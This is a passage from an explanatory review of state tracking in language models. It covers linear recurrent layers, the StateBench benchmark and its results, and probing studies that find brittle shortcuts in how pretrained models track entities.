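where αₜ is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. With αₜ = βₜ = 1, the update erases whatever S holds under the key kₜ and writes the value vₜ there. With βₜ = 0, it changes nothing. That is a flip-flop in a single layer, at fixed precision and for any length, without the ever sharper attention that a transformer needs. Stacking these layers gives every aperiodic automaton even with non-negative eigenvalues, and allowing negative ones extends this to all finite automata.

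### What recurrence costs

Speed depends on where the recurrence is. RegularGPT needs nine rounds for 500 symbols, while a transformer with one repetition per symbol needs 500 rounds, in training as well as in use. A linear recurrent network has a clear advantage over a scratchpad because it can train with a parallel scan and then generate text one token at a time with a fixed-size state.

A state of fixed size can't retain everything, though. A transformer keeps its entire input available, so it can often look up an old fact instead of storing it in a state. Mozer and colleagues suggest that this is why transformers do so well despite their weakness at state tracking. Grazzi and colleagues reproduce a comparison of how well models with 1.3 billion parameters extract information from documents. On web pages, the transformer scored 66.6, DeltaNet 49.5 and Mamba 41.4. On regulatory documents,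 they scored 27.4, 17.2 and 6.2. But on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, DeltaNet scored 37.4 and the transformer 31.5.

Many recent models therefore combine recurrent layers with attention layers, which are included for recall. In theory, a Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues can already simulate every finite automaton, so it doesn't need attention for that.

Negative eigenvalues themselves seem to do little harm. Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet models of up to 1.3 billion parameters without instability. The modified models predicted ordinary text slightly worse during training but did better on code and mathematics. Results on information extraction were mixed. At 340 million parameters, the change raised DeltaNet's SQuAD score from 28.7 to 33.1 but lowered its score on the regulatory documents from 11.8 to 6.6.

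Mozer and colleagues want a stronger kind of recurrence, in which high layers at one position feed into low layers at the next. This would allow arbitrary updates, not just those that matrices can express, but the network could no longer process all positions of a training text at once. They propose training an ordinary transformer in parallel first and adding the recurrence late, or passing the state along only once per sentence. For finite automata, there is little reason to sacrifice parallel training, because linear recurrent networks can already represent every update they require.

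## Do large language models show the same weaknesses?

Large language models show a similar pattern of weaknesses, but not necessarily for the same reasons. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduced the StateBench benchmark in November 2026. On it, leading models from September 2026 could follow variables that a long program set or overwrote, but failed when the program incremented or swapped them. Accuracy alone can't show why such failures happen. Studies of smaller language models' internals have found some brittle shortcuts, but not the ones that small transformers learn when trained on automata.

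### Four versions of one program

StateBench gives a model a list of assignments and asks for the final value of every variable. At the easiest level, variables keep their first value. At the other three, the program overwrites them, adds to them or swaps them. The four levels correspond, in order, to r-trivial, aperiodic, solvable and all finite automata.

The researchers first generate a program that mixes swaps with overwriting. They then derive the three easier versions from it, line by line. This small example uses numbers from one of their samples:

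| Line | Swapped | Incremented | Overwritten | Written once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a = 8 | a = 8 | a = 8 | a = 8 |
| 2 | c = 10 | c = 10 | c = 10 | c = 10 |
| 3 | t = 81 | t = 81 | t = 81 | t = 81 |
| 4 | a = 38 | a = 38 | a = 38 | a = 8 |
| 5 | t = a | t = t + 57 | t = 38 | t = 81 |
| 6 | a = c | a = a + 72 | a = 10 | a = 8 |
| 7 | c = t | c = c + 28 | c = 38 | c = 10 |
| Final a, c, t | 10, 38, 38 | 10, 38, 38 | 10, 38, 38 | 8, 10, 81 |

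*Additions are modulo 100.*

Lines 5 to 7 of the first version swap a and c, using t as temporary storage. The next two versions produce the same values at every step, but in different ways. To find the final value of c in the "overwritten" version, a model needs only the latest assignment to c. In the "incremented" version, it needs every increment since c was last set. In the "swapped" version, it has to trace the value back through t to a.

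All four versions have the same variables and assign to them on the same lines. A difference in accuracy between levels therefore can't come from the number of variables or assignments.

The evaluation programs have 8 to 64,000 assignments and 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables, plus the temporary one. At most 64 assignments in a program are overwrites, so the longest programs at the hardest level consist almost entirely of swaps. Swaps among two or four variables generate only solvable groups, so only the programs with 8 or 16 variables go beyond the solvable class.

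### Training from scratch

The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on programs of 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on programs of up to 64,000. They compared transformers, Gated DeltaNet (the linear recurrent network described in the previous section) and hybrids of the two.

| Network | Written once, overwritten | Incremented | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no position encoding | Learned, but declines right after 256 | Fails to generalize | Not fully learned, even up to 256 |
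| Transformer, rotary encoding | Learned, declines after roughly 2,500 | Fails to generalize | Not fully learned, even up to 256 |
| Gated DeltaNet, eigenvalues 0 to 1 | Perfect | Perfect | Learned, but declines right after 256 |
| Gated DeltaNet, eigenvalues −1 to 1 | Perfect | Perfect | Learned, declines after roughly 2,500 |

The hybrids did about as well as the recurrent networks they contained.

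The recurrent networks' advantage fits the theory, but the transformers' failure on variables that never change does not. Tasks at this level have C-RASP programs, and Yang and colleagues' transformers generalized on such tasks to ten times the training length. The researchers selected their most successful networks, which may explain part of the difference. Diluted attention doesn't obviously explain the failure, because longer programs at this level also repeat the right answer more often.

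Even the networks with negative eigenvalues stopped generalizing on swaps, although suitable weights exist for programs of any length.

### Pretrained open models

Next, the researchers tested models trained on ordinary text and code. The largest were two 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a transformer and a hybrid that includes Gated DeltaNet layers with negative eigenvalues. The models chose among five possible final states, so guessing would score 20 per cent.

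Nearly all the models did well when variables never changed. When the program overwrote variables, the 7-billion-parameter models reached only about 90 per cent accuracy, which fell further on longer inputs. Every model performed at chance on swaps, at every length.

The models fail at every length, more likely because they didn't learn the task in pretraining in a form they could use here than because they learned a shortcut that breaks on long inputs. A lack of layers can't be the reason, since a program with eight assignments has room for only two swaps. The architecture can't be the main problem either, since the hybrid can in principle track any finite automaton.

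The models' accuracy depended heavily on wording. The researchers presented each program in six formats, including code, spreadsheet instructions and descriptions of people moving between rooms. One format, adapted from a long-context test called RULER, scatters statements about "magic numbers" through unrelated prose. On variables that never change, small models were nearly perfect in this format and close to chance in the spreadsheet format. The main results use each model's best format, so they are more likely to overstate its ability than to understate it.

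### Frontier models

The researchers also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google, Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI. These models had to write out the final values themselves. All four did well on the two easier levels, but on increments and swaps their accuracy fell to chance once inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The longest programs averaged about 15 tokens per assignment, so these lengths correspond to roughly 700 to 4,400 assignments.

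*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* doesn't specify how much written reasoning the models could use or whether they could run code. This is a serious gap, because a model that can run code could solve any of these programs exactly. The results therefore don't establish whether the failures came from parallel computation or from a scratchpad. They also don't cover any model released in November 2026.

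Earlier results suggest that the setting can matter a lot. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running sum. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps. With written reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single response with half of its attempts still correct, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, reached 432 by the same measure. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 3,000 steps.

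A running sum is similar to StateBench's increments, though StateBench has several variables to track. It would be surprising if models a year newer failed so badly while writing out every step. They may have skipped steps, or the extra variables may have made each step harder.

Access to tools can also change the result considerably. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), by Guo, Wu and Yiu, models solved 76 to 94 per cent of a set of permutation puzzles with tools and 17 to 42 per cent with written reasoning alone. But solving these puzzles requires finding moves that lead to a target, so the gap reflects search as well as state tracking. One of the three authors is affiliated with AI companies that may have a commercial interest in tool use.

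### Does real code need the harder levels?

To find out whether the harder levels matter in practice, the StateBench paper compares its programs with CruxEval, a collection of Python functions with sample inputs and outputs. It measures each program's sensitivity, meaning the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could affect the final output. The median was 0.08 for the two easier levels, 0.76 for increments and 0.75 for swaps. The CruxEval functions clustered at very low and very high values.

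The researchers conclude that real code often requires the harder kinds of state tracking. Their measurements show that many functions depend on nearly all of their steps, but high sensitivity can have other causes. Adding up a list of numbers is highly sensitive, for example, but involves neither swaps nor a modular counter. A very short function may also be highly sensitive just because it uses every line. The theorem behind the comparison concerns how sensitivity grows as inputs get longer, so it doesn't establish the level of a single short function.

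Within the hardest level, the directly trained models did perform worse on more sensitive programs. Starting training with the least sensitive programs made almost no difference, apart from a small benefit for transformers with rotary encoding at familiar lengths.

### Several causes, one falling curve

A brittle shortcut would make accuracy decline on longer inputs, but other problems also cause this, including difficulty retrieving the right value. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested models on lists that overwrite the same keys many times. With few updates, models were mostly right, and their errors were usually values from just before the latest one. As the number of updates grew, the errors came from much earlier in the list, and eventually models gave values that had never appeared. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that old values interfered with new ones more than new values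 interfered with old ones in all 39 models it tested.

These errors resemble both the flip-flop failures on strings with many writes and the mistakes language models made in the 2023 light-switch stories. But the frontier models in StateBench did well when they only had to find the latest write, so a general inability to retrieve values from long inputs can't explain their failures.

Small retrieval errors could still make a model do well on overwriting and badly on increments, even if its method of adding increments were sound. Suppose a model misreads one assignment in a thousand. It would be right 99.9 per cent of the time when the answer depends on one assignment, but only 14 per cent of the time when it depends on 2,000 increments (0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.14).

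Some failures occur on inputs so short that neither length nor depth can be the cause. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) measures the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes. GPT-5.2's limit for parity was four digits, because it got 11000 wrong. One possible reason is that language models often read several digits as a single token. GPT-5.2 is an older model, so the example is more useful as a warning about interpreting failures than as a measure of current ability.

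### When models write out their steps

Written reasoning adds another source of error. Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026), in *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, asked four models to carry out one transition at a time and explain each part of it. A Turing machine can write on an unlimited tape, so it is more powerful than a finite automaton, but every step still follows a fixed table. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but its accuracy was below 25 per cent from 60 transitions onward. The models had the complete rules and the current tape available, so they didn't need to compress many steps into one.

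Sinha and colleagues found that such errors can lead to more errors. When they inserted mistakes into a model's earlier answers, the model made more mistakes later, even though they scored each new step separately. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason in writing before each answer did not.

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) separated the benefits of fresh reasoning from those of keeping old notes. Their models had to move unlocked files into an archive. From time to time, the models were told in a message that a file's lock had changed, but not whether it was now open or closed. Each lock is therefore a parity bit that the model can also set directly.

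Without written reasoning, 22.8 per cent of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke a lock rule, although only three locks changed in each eight-turn episode. When the model reasoned in writing before each command, the rate fell to between 1.4 and 2.3 per cent. Keeping the reasoning from earlier turns made little difference in these short episodes. Replacing the reasoning with the same number of dots didn't produce the benefit, so the content of the reasoning mattered.

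Old notes could even cause errors. In 75 test cases, an earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked, and then a new message announced a change to its lock. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B wrongly moved the newly locked file in 31 cases when it could see its notes, but in only 10 when it couldn't. Fresh reasoning reduced the 31 errors to 21. In all 21, the file's lock had also changed earlier, and the model wrongly concluded that the file was unlocked. When the researchers numbered the messages and reran the test, the model made half as many errors, which suggests that it had been confusing one change with another.

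### Inside pretrained models

Researchers can begin to separate these explanations by examining a model's internals, but outsiders can do this only when a company publishes the weights. The four frontier models in StateBench are closed, so this kind of evidence comes from smaller open models.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on stories in which objects are added to, removed from and moved between seven boxes. The model then has to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". If a model updated the whole state as it read, a probe should find the location of every object just before the answer. In CodeLlama-13B, such probes were right for fewer than 30 per cent of the objects mentioned, compared with about 12 per cent by chance. Probes that tested only whether an object was in the box in question were right nearly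 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

If the model applied one operation after another, the box's earlier contents would also appear in earlier layers, but they didn't. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant operations in parallel, and only once it reaches the question. They found the same in Llama-3.1-70B. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found scans in models fine-tuned on permutations. One likely reason for the difference is that the stories name each object whenever it moves, so a model can often find the answer without composing the updates.

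A closer look at removal revealed a brittle shortcut. When a story removed an object from one box, the models marked the object itself as removed, without properly linking this mark to the box. This works in the original test, where no object is in two boxes. Tang and colleagues predicted three situations in which it should fail, and tested them:

| Change to the story | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
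|---|---|---|
| Removes an object from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% |
| Removes one of two identical objects | 56% | 27% |
| Removes an object, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

*Share of stories in which the model wrongly left out the object.*

When the researchers erased the mark inside the model, the missing object reappeared in 24 to 74 per cent of the failures, depending on the model and the situation. This is much stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because the researchers predicted new errors from the mechanism and corrected many of them by changing it. The mechanism is a shortcut in both senses, because it computes in parallel and relies on a regularity of the test. The larger model's near-perfect score in the last row shows that the weakness varies between models.

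*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) found that four Gemma and Llama models also tended to resolve swaps only when asked a question. Suppose box R contains a rabbit and box S a sock, and the story swaps their contents. When asked about R, the models used the swap to look up the original contents of S, rather than updating the contents of both boxes when the swap occurred. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for 89 per cent accuracy, while random sets of 38 heads reached 34 per cent.

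This method works well for one swap, but a long series would require following references from box to box. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that open-weight models' state updates broke down at three or more swaps. The models could still report the last swap and use a state supplied by the researchers, so their main difficulty seems to have been combining the swaps. This fits a limited parallel method better than poor retrieval, but it doesn't show which method the models use.

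Other failures arise after a model has computed useful information, so a wrong final answer is weak evidence that the model failed to track the state at all. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) examined six models as they followed a variable through Python programs. When a model gave the wrong value, a probe recovered the right one about six to nine times as often as guessing would. The right value was often the model's second choice, and the probe never did better than the model's own output scores. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) traced a counting failure to the way information moves through the network.
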